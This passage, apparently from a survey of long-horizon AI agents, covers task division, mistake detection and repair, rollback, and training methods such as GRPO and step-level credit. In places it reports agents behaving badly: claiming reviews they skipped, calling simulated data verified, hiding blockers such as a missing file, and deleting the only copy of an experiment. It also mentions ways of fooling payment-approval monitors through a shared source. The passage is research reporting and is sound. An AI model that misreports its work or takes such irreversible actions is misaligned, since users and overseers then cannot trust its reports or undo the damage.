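| 10 | 9 | 12% |
| 5 | 19 | 16% |
| 1 | 99 | 5% |

Anchan and Sen chose these numbers as an illustration. In their example, dividing the work helps greatly, but using a new agent for every step is worse than using one for every five because the risk from 99 handoffs outweighs the benefit of shorter prompts. MAKER could avoid this problem because its handoffs contained the complete state of the puzzle and it used voting on each one.

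They also tested the idea on a real ledger task with one model. They predicted that a chain of five-step agents would overtake a single agent at about ten steps, based on the single agent's error rate and the measured loss at handoffs. The chain did outperform the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test fewer than 20 steps, so they haven't confirmed the crossover point.

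Dividing a task among several agents can also reduce performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that every multi-agent design it tested did worse on sequential planning, by between 39% and 70%. The computing budget was fixed, so tokens used for coordination weren't available for planning. On web navigation, where agents can explore separately, a design without a central manager improved performance by 9.2%.

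The same paper estimates that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. This threshold is at best a rough guide, since COMPASS improved on a single agent that already scored 58.6% on GAIA, although COMPASS could use more tokens.

Even for a single agent, a more detailed plan can lower the success rate. In *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 into one to ten subgoals. The success rate rose as the number of subgoals increased to six, then fell. They explain that large subgoals leave too much to do at once, while very small ones set milestones where the agent can't sensibly stop.

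In one of these tasks, the agent had to schedule batches of requests to a language model. When given a full ten-step plan, it kept revising intermediate decisions and never reached a solution. It succeeded when given only the first three steps (read the inputs, identify the feasible sizes and choose shared shapes) and planned the rest itself. This is a single case, but it suggests that a harness may do better to specify how a task begins and let the agent adapt after that.

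How well a task is divided can matter more than how many parts it is divided into. Anchan and Sen describe a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which six systems that divide work automatically did worse than simple voting on almost every test, often at more than ten times the cost. The systems also failed on one task with a lot of context, where a division designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

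## Noticing and repairing mistakes during a run

An agent will still make mistakes however well a harness divides its task, and in the three-state model its survival on a long task depends heavily on repairing them. To repair a mistake fully, the agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the step where it went wrong, correct the belief behind that step, and undo whatever the mistake changed in the world.

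The agent in the simulated software company that renamed its administrator account "Alex Turner", messaged the wrong colleague and waited 81 turns for a reply did none of these. According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, two of the results it received contained evidence of the mistake. A full repair might have gone like this:

1. After a few turns without a reply, the agent suspects a mistake instead of assuming that Alex is slow.
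2. It goes back through its actions and finds the renamed account and the misdirected message.
3. It drops the belief that it has asked Alex.
4. It restores the account's old name, tells the colleague to ignore the message and sends the question to Alex.

An agent can do some of these parts without the others. If it had noticed the silence and sent the same colleague a reminder, it would have detected a problem but kept its false belief. If it had then found the real Alex and finished the job, it would have passed a test of the outcome, but the company would still have had an administrator's account under an employee's name.

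### Evidence that no agent used

Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, looking for the first three parts and any attempt at the fourth. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection in which teams of agents try to answer research questions. Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, any evidence against it, and how the agents responded.

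In the Who&When runs, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, the most common kind of fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information (42%), followed by fabrication (26%), in which an agent asserted something it had never observed. Some agents passed a tool a made-up placeholder, such as the file path "path_to_local_copy", and the tool reported success.

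In 68 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 32 of those, the evidence was already there when the agent made the mistake. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input, but no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. In one, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

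Noticing a problem didn't keep these runs from failing either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually with a retry or a new plan. Four responses removed part of the false state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the belief that had caused the problem, so the agent got stuck again in a slightly different way.

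This last result shows what unsuccessful repairs have in common, but not how often agents succeed at repair. The study covers only failed runs, and in each it records a fault whose consequences lasted until the end, so it leaves out mistakes that the agents fully repaired. In 11 runs, the recorded fault came later than the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, mostly because the agents had repaired the earlier mistake and then failed because of another one.

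There are other reasons for caution. A language model did the annotation, and the step it chose as the origin of the mistake was within one step of the human label in only 59% of the Who&When runs. The systems are also older, from collections published in 2025. In about 16 of the 29 runs by one of them, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the lead agent. The harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written, so the agents had no further chance to use the evidence.

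### How often agents recover from a first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) included successful runs as well as failed ones so they could estimate how often agents recovered from mistakes. Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs on coding, command-line and bioinformatics tasks. The researchers released 1,423 of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and a mistake as recovered from if the agent still completed the task.

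By this measure, agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged the mistake in its visible reasoning. When agents did notice, it was usually because the environment had returned an error message. They caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven.

In coding, the agents' reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, but they still completed the task 72% of the time. On the command line, they usually noticed the mistake but completed the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from tests, which can reveal a coding error even if the agent's reasoning missed it and then confirm the repair.

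That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The command-line tasks may simply have been harder, and some of the coding mistakes may have been harmless, in which case the agent "recovered" without repairing anything. A better experiment would give agents the same tasks with and without the test results. The overall rate of 30.5% also reflects the mix of tasks as much as the agents' ability, because almost three quarters of the runs were on the command line. With equal numbers of coding and command-line runs, it would be about 45%.

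Mistakes came in clusters. In coding, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. On the command line, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Self-conditioning may contribute to this, but so could a false belief that causes several wrong steps in a row, or a difficult stretch of the task.

In 84.1% of the failed coding and command-line runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a supervisor who checked only that step would have missed most of the failures. The recovery figures exclude about 43% of failed runs because those runs had no single turning point.

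### Problems that nobody announces

In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on error messages in newer models. They put 14 agents, each with a different model in the same harness, into an online survival game for seven hours. The agents had to find food, make equipment, build houses and fight monsters, and the effects of their actions persisted.

The agents nearly always recovered when the game signaled a problem. Every agent that ran out of food eventually found some and ate it. Every agent that tried to build in a forbidden place eventually found a permitted one, although MiMo-V2.6-Pro received 468 rejections along the way. So an error message can make an agent change something without helping it understand what to change.

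The agents did less well with the door lock, which produced no message. A complete house had 37 pieces, and the game displayed a running count. The same page of the guide explained how to fit the lock, which took only two units of wood and one of stone. Five agents finished all 37 pieces, but only three fitted the lock. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other activities as soon as the count reached 37.

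Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept agents focused during hundreds of steps of gathering and building, while the lock had no counter. Five houses in one seven-hour session are too few to establish this, and an agent might have decided that a lock wasn't worth the trouble. An easy test would be to include the lock in the count, so that the game showed 37 out of 38 until the agent fitted it.

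In an experiment that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, researchers planted faults in tool results. Agents flagged 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. The wrong date in the Lisbon trip is the harder kind to catch, because 15 May is a plausible date.

### Finding where a run went wrong

After a run has clearly failed, someone still has to find the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models whole trajectories from TRAVERSE and asked them to identify it. The best accuracy was 26.8% on coding runs and 32.3% on command-line runs, and accuracy fell as trajectories got longer.

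Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, report much higher scores. They had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong, and asked 20 models to do the same. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking on, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly and correctly identified the first error in 65.8% of runs.

These runs were shorter, however, averaging about 3 to 16 steps depending on the task group. The 65.8% also includes error-free runs, where a judge only had to find nothing wrong, whereas TRAVERSE's localisation scores cover only runs that contain a mistake.

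The gap between 81.6% and 65.8% is partly due to how Fan and colleagues labelled the steps. They counted every step that depended on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake. In the Lisbon trip, steps 3 to 12 would all be wrong. A judge that noticed nothing until the flight booking at step 6 would mislabel only steps 3, 4 and 5, so it would score 75% on the steps but miss the origin of the mistake. An agent that trusted this judge would rebook the flights and keep the wrong date.

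The judges also tended to label too many steps as correct. Rahman and colleagues had to prevent the same habit when they trained Scout, a small model with four billion parameters, to find mistakes. Suppose a run has 30 steps, three of them wrong. A judge that calls every step correct gets all the correct steps right and none of the wrong ones, so the average of the two rates is 50%, although it has found nothing. Scout's training reward for failed runs therefore multiplies the two rates:

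*R*<sub>step</sub> = *R*<sub>c</sub> × *R*<sub>i</sub>

Here *R*<sub>c</sub> is the share of correct steps that the judge labels correct, and *R*<sub>i</sub> is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. The lazy judge now scores 1 × 0 = 0. A judge that catches two of the three mistakes and wrongly flags three of the 27 correct steps scores 0.89 × 0.67 = 0.59. A smaller part of the reward depends on whether Scout correctly judges that the run contains a mistake.

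Scout found the first mistake in a run more accurately than the much larger models, even in bioinformatics runs, which it had not seen in training. Rahman and colleagues then used it to choose the best of several finished attempts at the same task. Success rates rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. This method discards bad attempts instead of repairing them, which is fine in a test environment but not for an agent that books flights, because the agent would buy tickets on every attempt.

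### Training a model to recover

In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) tried to teach the agent itself to recover from its own mistakes. They first tested Qwen3-8B without this training on two sets of conversational tool-use tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra, as judge, found at least one error in 83.7% of the runs. The agent later recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps and corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs with errors.

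ReflectPO creates practice in recovery from the model's own attempts:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training system saves the state of the environment after each action.
2. The system looks for attempts that began identically but then took different actions and earned different rewards. It also looks for loops, in which an attempt repeats the same actions and gets the same results.
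3. A stronger model reads the suspicious stretch and writes a hint about what to reconsider.
4. The system restores the environment to a saved point, usually after the mistake, adds the hint to the prompt and lets the model continue.
5. If the new ending earns more than the old one, training makes its actions more likely. If it earns less, training makes them less likely.

The model usually has to deal with the consequences of its mistake, because they are still present in the restored environment. The training update leaves the hint out of the prompt, so the model learns to take the better actions without being told. For a recovery attempt with reward *r*′ and an original attempt with reward *r*, the strength of the update depends on

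*A* = (*r*′ − *r*) / σ, limited to the range from −1 to 1

where σ is a measure of how much rewards vary between branches in the same batch.

In one run with the trained model, a user asked for a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 yuan. The agent converted the amount to 2,857.14 dollars but set the limit to 20,000. It then reread its previous call, realised that the tool expected dollars and replaced the limit. The agent completed all four parts of the repair in a single step, partly because the correct figure was in the last result and the setting was easy to overwrite.

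Qwen3-8B's overall score rose from 39.6 to 45.4. In Li and Cai's tests of simpler versions, ordinary reinforcement learning added 1.7 points, a finer way of crediting individual actions added 1.9, and practice from the hinted attempts added 2.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed the share of erroneous steps that the agent recovered from, and the full method raised that share by only 2.5 percentage points more. The trained model still failed to recover from about four in five errors. Much of its improvement came from making fewer errors.

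### What each remedy can see and reach

A remedy has to see the mistake and also be able to change whatever the mistake affected.

| Remedy | What it can see | What it can change | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The agent's own prompt | The agent's beliefs and next actions | Errors that follow from a belief the agent still trusts |
| Independent judge | The evidence it receives | The run, if the harness lets it interrupt | Errors in sources it shares with the agent |
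| Tests | The properties they check | Nothing directly, but a failure can prompt a repair | Everything else, including damage done along the way |
| Re-checking the environment | The current state of outside systems | Outdated or false beliefs about that state | Facts that those systems don't hold |
| Checkpoint and rollback | Nothing, so something else has to trigger it | The state that the harness saved | Bad plans inside the saved state, and effects outside it |

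Self-review takes the fewest resources of any remedy, but the agent starts its review with the same beliefs that produced the mistake. It also works only if the agent actually does the review. In another experiment that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't disclose the gap.

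An independent judge helps most when it reads evidence that the agent did not use. In the Lisbon trip, a judge that saw only the agent's note would approve flights for a workshop on 15 May, while one that opened the invitation would catch the error. COMPASS's Meta-Thinker works as a judge that can interrupt a run.

The same point applies to a second judge. If *M*<sub>1</sub> means that the first check misses an error and *M*<sub>2</sub> that the second does, the chance that both miss it is

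Pr(*M*<sub>1</sub>) × Pr(*M*<sub>2</sub> | *M*<sub>1</sub>)

Suppose each of two checks misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. But if they read the same faulty source and the second misses 80% of what the first missed, 16% get through, only slightly fewer than the 20% that one check misses. A study of payment-approval systems, also cited by Wang, Wen and colleagues, found that every reliable way to fool the monitors used a source they shared. Requiring agreement between independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule for counting the monitors' votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

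Test results are clearer than judges' assessments, but they only apply to what the tests cover. Re-checking the environment is useful when a belief is about something the agent can look up. The agent in the software company could have found the real Alex Turner by opening the user directory, but the Lisbon agent would have learned nothing about the workshop even by checking every flight with the airline.

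For each of the 95 failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues' annotator judged which remedies would have made the fault visible and reached the affected state. An independent judge would have done so in 74% of runs, a fixed statement of the task's requirements in 67%, re-checking the environment in 43% and tests in 21%. These figures are the annotator's judgments, not results from rerunning the agents with the remedies in place. A judge with access to the evidence might still have ignored it, as the agents did, and TRAVERSE suggests this would happen often.

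### Why rollback replays plans and leaves messages sent

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state, sometimes with its files, and rollback returns the agent to that copy. The annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough to fix it in 35 of the 95 runs. A checkpoint would have both revealed and fixed the fault in only one, because saving a copy doesn't detect faults.

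In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. If the Lisbon harness saved a checkpoint after step 4 and restored it when the visitor page rejected the registration, the saved state would still contain 15 May. Restoring a checkpoint from before step 3 would remove the wrong note, but the same model would read the same invitation and might make the same mistake. The harness has to give the model information from the failed attempt, such as "the client has no workshop on 15 May". ReflectPO's hints provide this kind of information during training.

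Rollback also can't undo changes in systems that the harness doesn't control. If the agent in the software company went back to before it renamed the account, it would have no record of the change, but the chat system would still show the new name and the colleague would still have the message. To correct the name and send an apology, the agent would need a log of its outside actions that survived the rollback.

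Without such a log, rollback can make matters worse. If the airline books four seats but its confirmation never arrives, an agent that returns to the step before the booking will buy four more. Ordinary software prevents this with an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. But if an agent's model words the second request differently, a key computed from the text won't match. In LIMBO, a 2026 benchmark described by Wang, Wen and colleagues, attaching a key to every such action lowered the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. In another benchmark, UndoBench, retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

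Some newer systems hold outside actions in a queue until the whole set has passed a check, so the agent doesn't need to undo them. This would suit the Lisbon trip, where the agent could prepare all its bookings and try the visitor page before paying for anything, but not a task where the agent needs the answer to one message before it can write the next.

Deleting files can be as final as sending a message, even on the agent's own computer. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The run still passed its final test. In a wider audit of their runs, they found 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task and 75% of them irreversible. An agent has to check irreversible actions before taking them.

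### Obstacles the agent does not mention

When an agent can't repair a problem itself, a person may be able to, but only if the agent reports it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

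If a user asks for a summary of five reports and the agent summarizes only four because the fifth file is missing, the user may have no way to tell. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced such unreported omissions. This suggests that the models had often detected the problem and could report it when told to, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

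## Training agents on long tasks

Developers can work around a model's weaknesses on long tasks with a harness, or try to remove them through training. In the simplest kind of training, called behaviour cloning, they collect runs in which a person or a stronger model completed a task, and train the model to imitate them by predicting each action from the text before it.

### Why copying good runs is not enough

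A model trained only on good runs learns what to do when everything is going well. In the Lisbon trip, every good run would contain the right date, so none would show what to do when the agent gets the date wrong, books the flights, and then finds that the client's visitor page rejects a registration. Without an example to copy, the agent may take a step that leads to a situation even less like those in its training.

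In 2010, Ross and Bagnell worked out how much this can cost. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of their argument. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the learner departs from it with probability *ε* at each step. Each wrong step costs one point, and in the worst case the learner is lost after its first error and gets every later step wrong too. In a task of *H* steps, the first error comes at step *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*t*−1</sup> and costs *H* − *t* + 1 points. Adding this up over all the steps gives an expected loss of at most roughly

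min(*H*, *εH*²)

With an error rate of 1%, the learner loses 0.75 points on average in a 12-step task and 2.8 in a 24-step task. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss because the learner has twice as many chances to make a first error, and that error ruins about twice as many steps. If each error lost the learner only the point for that step, the average losses would be 0.12 and 0.24.

The error rate in this argument is the learner's rate in situations that the expert reaches, which is the only rate that good runs can measure. A method called DAgger instead lets the learner act. The expert then gives the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers and tries again. If the learner's error rate is *ε* in the situations it reaches itself, and each error loses at most *u* steps before the learner is back on track, the expected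 loss is at most *uεH*, which grows only in proportion to the task's length. With *u* = 3, the expected loss in the 24-step task would be at most 0.72 points.

DAgger can't help if the agent has no way to recover from a mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* constructs environments that force errors to compound, and proves that in the worst case no method that queries the expert improves on behaviour cloning. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) also shows that behaviour cloning's worst-case error grows quadratically with the length of the task.

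A later result is more encouraging. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses training with logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. For an expert that always acts the same way, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the expert's (a measure of how much two distributions differ) is at most

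2 ln(|Π| / *δ*) / *n*

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Here *n* is the number of expert runs and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, one of which has to be the expert's. Doubling the number of runs halves the bound, while doubling the length of the task leaves it unchanged.

This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who start from a given error rate per step rather than a number of complete runs. But length can still matter in the newer bound. Longer tasks need longer demonstrations, and if they also need a larger set of policies, |Π| grows.

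Training on longer demonstrations can also teach agents to keep working when they should stop. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained on runs of different lengths. The agent trained on the longest runs, labelled 16K, was the most persistent at recovering from problems. But on a simple web-scraping task, it often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting issue and then broke the script while trying to fix it. The 8K agent, trained on shorter runs, solved a text-editing task in five of eight attempts and the 16K agent in three, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all tasks, though, 89% of the 8K agent's successful runs finished within 20 rounds, compared with 81% for the 16K agent.

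An agent can also generate its own training examples. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), web agents attempted tasks with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps, then trained on the attempts that succeeded. A short limit produced fewer successes and therefore less training data. With the 20-step limit, the agents learned slowly at first, because a successful run can contain useless steps that the agent also learns to copy.

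### One reward for a whole run

Reinforcement learning uses failed runs too. The agent attempts a task and receives a reward, and training makes its actions more or less likely depending on that reward. Often the only reward comes at the end, for example 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for that result is called the credit-assignment problem.

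Suppose an agent attempts the Lisbon trip four times. Three runs are correct and receive a reward of 1. In the fourth, the agent buys nonrefundable seats at step 6 but does the other eleven steps correctly, and a check at the end gives it 0.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares attempts at the same task. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, write the signal for run *i*, called its advantage, as

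*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*R<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a tiny constant)

The constant only prevents division by zero. Here the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each successful run has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58 and the failed run has −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. The formula has no step index, so training applies −1.73 to every action in the failed run, including the correct reading of the invitation at step 3.

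With step-level credit, each step gets its own score. For example, a checker might give 1 to a right step and 0 to a wrong one, and the method would compare each step's score with the score for the same step in the other three runs.

| Step | Whole-run credit | Step-level credit |
|---|---|---|
| Nonrefundable booking in the failed run | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Each of the other eleven steps in the failed run | −1.73 | 0 |
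| Refundable booking in each successful run | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Each of the other eleven steps in a successful run | +0.58 | 0 |

Whole-run credit works better than the second row suggests, because averaging over enough runs can identify the bad step. For example, if step 3 was identical in all four runs, it received +0.58 three times and −1.73 once, which add up to about zero.

Training on longer tasks requires averaging over more runs. Suppose the agent makes the correct booking at step 6 and has a 95% chance of getting each of the other steps right. A 12-step run still fails 43% of the time, and training then discourages the correct booking. A 100-step run fails 99.4% of the time. Zheng and colleagues argue that, under some simplifying assumptions, the variance of the training signal grows in proportion to the number of steps.

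If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and there is no training signal. With eight attempts per group, an agent with 90% accuracy per step would fail all eight about 7% of the time on a 12-step task, but 98.6% of the time on a 60-step task. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that about 0.2% of runs were usable for training when the reward was for the final outcome, compared with about 95% under the paper's own method.

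Zheng and colleagues tested several training methods on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. The agent could fill only one cell per turn and received a reward only for a complete solution.

| Qwen3.5-4B | 5 cells | 10 cells | 15 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| GRPO | 85% | 68% | 41% |
| PPO | 91% | 56% | 0% |
| Agentic ESOpt | 90% | 63% | 53% |

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second model, the critic, to estimate how well a run is going after each turn, so that each turn gets its own credit. But the critic also has to learn from the final reward, and with 15 cells it never learned to make useful estimates. Agentic ESOpt makes small random changes to the whole model, tests each altered version on complete tasks, and moves the model towards the changes that did well, without assigning credit to actions.

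GRPO quadrupled the success rate at 15 cells, so a single final reward can still teach a model a good deal at that length. Each test used only 32 puzzles, and Agentic ESOpt's lead over GRPO was four puzzles. The longer puzzles also seem to have been harder per cell. If the untrained model had been equally accurate on every cell, its 64% success rate at 5 cells would imply 26% at 15.

### Scoring individual steps

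A process reward model is trained to score each step of a run. It can give the agent feedback even when every attempt fails, but the agent is then also trained on the model's scoring errors. Random errors would largely average out over many runs, but a reward model that tends to accept wrong steps, as the judges in AgentProcessBench did, would keep reinforcing the same mistakes.

An agent may also learn to write steps that score well without being good. Chen and colleagues warn that training and evaluation signals can share the same bias. If similar models scored the training steps and graded the final test, an agent that had learned to exploit that bias would appear to have improved even if it had not.

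The reported gains from finer-grained credit assignment vary widely. The gain was small in ReflectPO but much larger in a study of robot planning, where a program checked each step and the method needed no learned scorer.

### Teaching a robot to replan

In *Replan for Error Recovery*, Wang, Fan and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model to control a simulated robot arm. The model takes an image as input and outputs one of four actions: pick up an object, place it, return the arm to its home position, or declare the task done. They first trained it to imitate 20,435 runs, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

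Many practice attempts began from saved situations where something had already gone wrong. The robot might have handled the wrong object, its arm might be blocking the camera, or an object it needed might be missing. Like DAgger, this gives the model experience of what happens after a mistake, but here the model learns from the results of its actions instead of an expert's answers.

A program scores each situation *s* as

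*q*(*s*) = progress(*s*) − penalty(*s*)

and much of the reward for picking or placing an object is the change in this score. In one task, the robot has to put a knife in a steamer and a Rubik's cube in a wooden box. Picking up the knife raises the score by 0.5, and placing it in the steamer raises it by another 0.5. If the robot then picks up a candlestick that it should leave alone, it loses 0.5, and it regains 0.5 by putting the candlestick back on the table. The mistake and the repair cancel out, so these score changes give the robot no reason to make mistakes just to fix them. With whole-run credit, both actions would receive the same advantage.

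The method then compares each pick with other picks, and each placement with other placements, from six attempts at the same starting situation. The model also receives rewards for locating objects correctly and for the final result.

Wang, Fan and colleagues tested the model on 1,503 new tasks, about half of which had at most ten subtasks. Strict success means the robot finished without touching irrelevant objects or misplacing anything, and then declared the task done.

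| Model | Success, up to 10 subtasks | Success, more than 10 | Strict success, up to 10 | Strict success, more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 24.1% | 13.8% | 11.7% | 9.6% |
| Full method | 38.9% | 29.4% | 23.3% | 18.5% |
| Full method without practice from error situations | 35.0% | 15.0% | 16.6% | 11.7% |
| GRPO with whole-run credit | 17.8% | 10.0% | 12.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no extra training | 40.4% | 41.6% | 12.5% | 18.4% |
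| Qwen3.8-Max, no extra training | 65.4% | 45.0% | 30.2% | 24.2% |

Without practice from error situations, success fell by only four percentage points on the shorter tasks but by almost half on the longer ones. We would expect this from Ross and Bagnell's argument, since a longer task gives the robot more chances to reach a situation that never occurs in good runs.

The model performed worse when trained with whole-run credit than with imitation alone. But Wang, Fan and colleagues also removed the rewards for individual turns in that version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing one signal across a run. Another version kept the turn-by-turn comparisons and removed only the reward for each action's effect. It completed slightly more tasks than the full method (36.5% against 34.1%), but its strict success rate was half that of the full method. The action reward therefore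 seems to have made the robot's work cleaner without helping it finish more often.

A badly designed step reward can be worse than having none. When the step reward credited progress but no longer penalised errors, the model still completed 32.0% of tasks, but strict success fell to 2.8%.

The model corrected the initial error in 65.5% of recovery tests, up from 42.5% after imitation alone. Most of the improvement came from cases when the arm blocked the camera, where the rate rose from 40.7% to 89.2%. In those cases, the model only had to move the arm home as its next action. When it had to correct a wrongly handled object, the rate rose from 27.0% to 40.1%.

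### Making the training tasks shorter

Another approach is to shorten the chain of decisions during training. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) first asked whether length alone makes training harder. They built tasks that required the same decision rules and kind of reasoning but different numbers of actions. Their main model was Qwen3-1.7B, according to *horizon length* in labindex, an index of AI research.

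Longer tasks made training severely unstable. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), an online summary of the study, describes models that improved steadily and then suddenly collapsed. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to two problems. First, a model that acts one step at a time rarely finds a complete solution to a long task, so it has few successes to learn from. Second, when the model fails, training also discourages many actions that were correct. Lowering the probability of a correct action raises the probability of other outputs, some of which may be much worse. This could explain why performance can collapse instead of levelling off.

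*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tests two ways to reduce the number of decisions. The first lets the model bundle several actions into one turn, such as filling three Sudoku cells at once. According to WisPaper, bundles worked better when the model could choose their size. The second divides the task into subgoals with their own rewards, such as completing one of the nine 3×3 boxes. This resembles dividing a task at run time, but is meant to give the model clearer feedback while it learns. The paper reports more stable training and better performance on Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free one of them.

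Bundling could help because the model may be more accurate when it works out related cells together, and because training has to divide the credit among ten decisions instead of 30. It doesn't reduce the number of cells that have to be right. At a fixed accuracy of 98% per cell, a model has a 55% chance of filling 30 cells correctly, whether it takes 30 turns or ten. However, bundling commits the model to several actions before it sees the result of the first. That does little harm in Sudoku, where nothing unexpected happens, but on a website the first click may change the page.

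Models trained on shorter tasks could solve longer ones without further training, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalization. In WisPaper's example, a model trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45.

Higher accuracy per step could explain this without any new skill specific to long tasks. If training raised accuracy per cell from 98% to 99.5%, success would rise from 60% to 88% on puzzles with 25 empty cells, and from 40% to 80% on those with 45. WisPaper also reports that the models struggled with puzzles that needed a technique absent from their training.

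Sudoku is a favourable case because the board shows everything the model needs to choose its next move. A model can get better at filling cells without getting better at remembering an instruction from 80 steps earlier, such as a requirement that fares be refundable. The web navigation results are more relevant to the work agents usually do, though websites also show much of their current state on the page.

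*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* also points to length as the main obstacle. It studies offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. Many existing methods levelled off well below maximum performance, even with up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data.

### From short tasks to long ones

Developers can start training with short tasks and gradually lengthen them. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 50-step task only 0.5% of the time, so it would almost never receive a reward, but it would complete a five-step task 59% of the time. If practice on short tasks raised its accuracy to 99% per step, it would complete the 50-step task 61% of the time and could learn from that too.

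*h1* (2025) builds long training tasks by joining simple problems into chains, where each problem depends on the one before. The model receives a reward only for the final answer, and the chains get longer as training goes on. In a simplified mathematical model, the paper proves that the number of attempts needed to train directly on long chains grows exponentially with their length. It also proves that starting with short chains and lengthening them is equivalent to giving a reward at every step.

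Agents also need enough turns to finish, but a generous limit can waste computation. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) compared GRPO runs that allowed 15 or 50 turns per attempt. Beyond a certain point, extra turns brought no measurable gain, while each training step kept taking more computation. The paper's method, which adjusts the limit during training, used 25% fewer tokens than ordinary GRPO around the midpoint.

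Agents that start training on short tasks still need to train on long ones. The mathematical model in *h1* assumes that each position in a chain requires its own skill, which a model can't learn from shorter chains. Restoring an earlier version of an analysis, which was hardest for the models in LongDS-Bench, may be such a skill.

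## How long a task agents can complete now

The best-known measure of how long a task agents can complete is METR's time horizon, which defines a task's length as the time a human would take to do it. By this measure, the strongest agents reached about a working week in November 2026, up from about an hour in early 2025. The same agents do much worse on work that a program can't check.

### How METR measures a time horizon

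METR first measures how long its tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's human time is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the human time is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

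METR then runs each agent six times on every task, with limits on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results:

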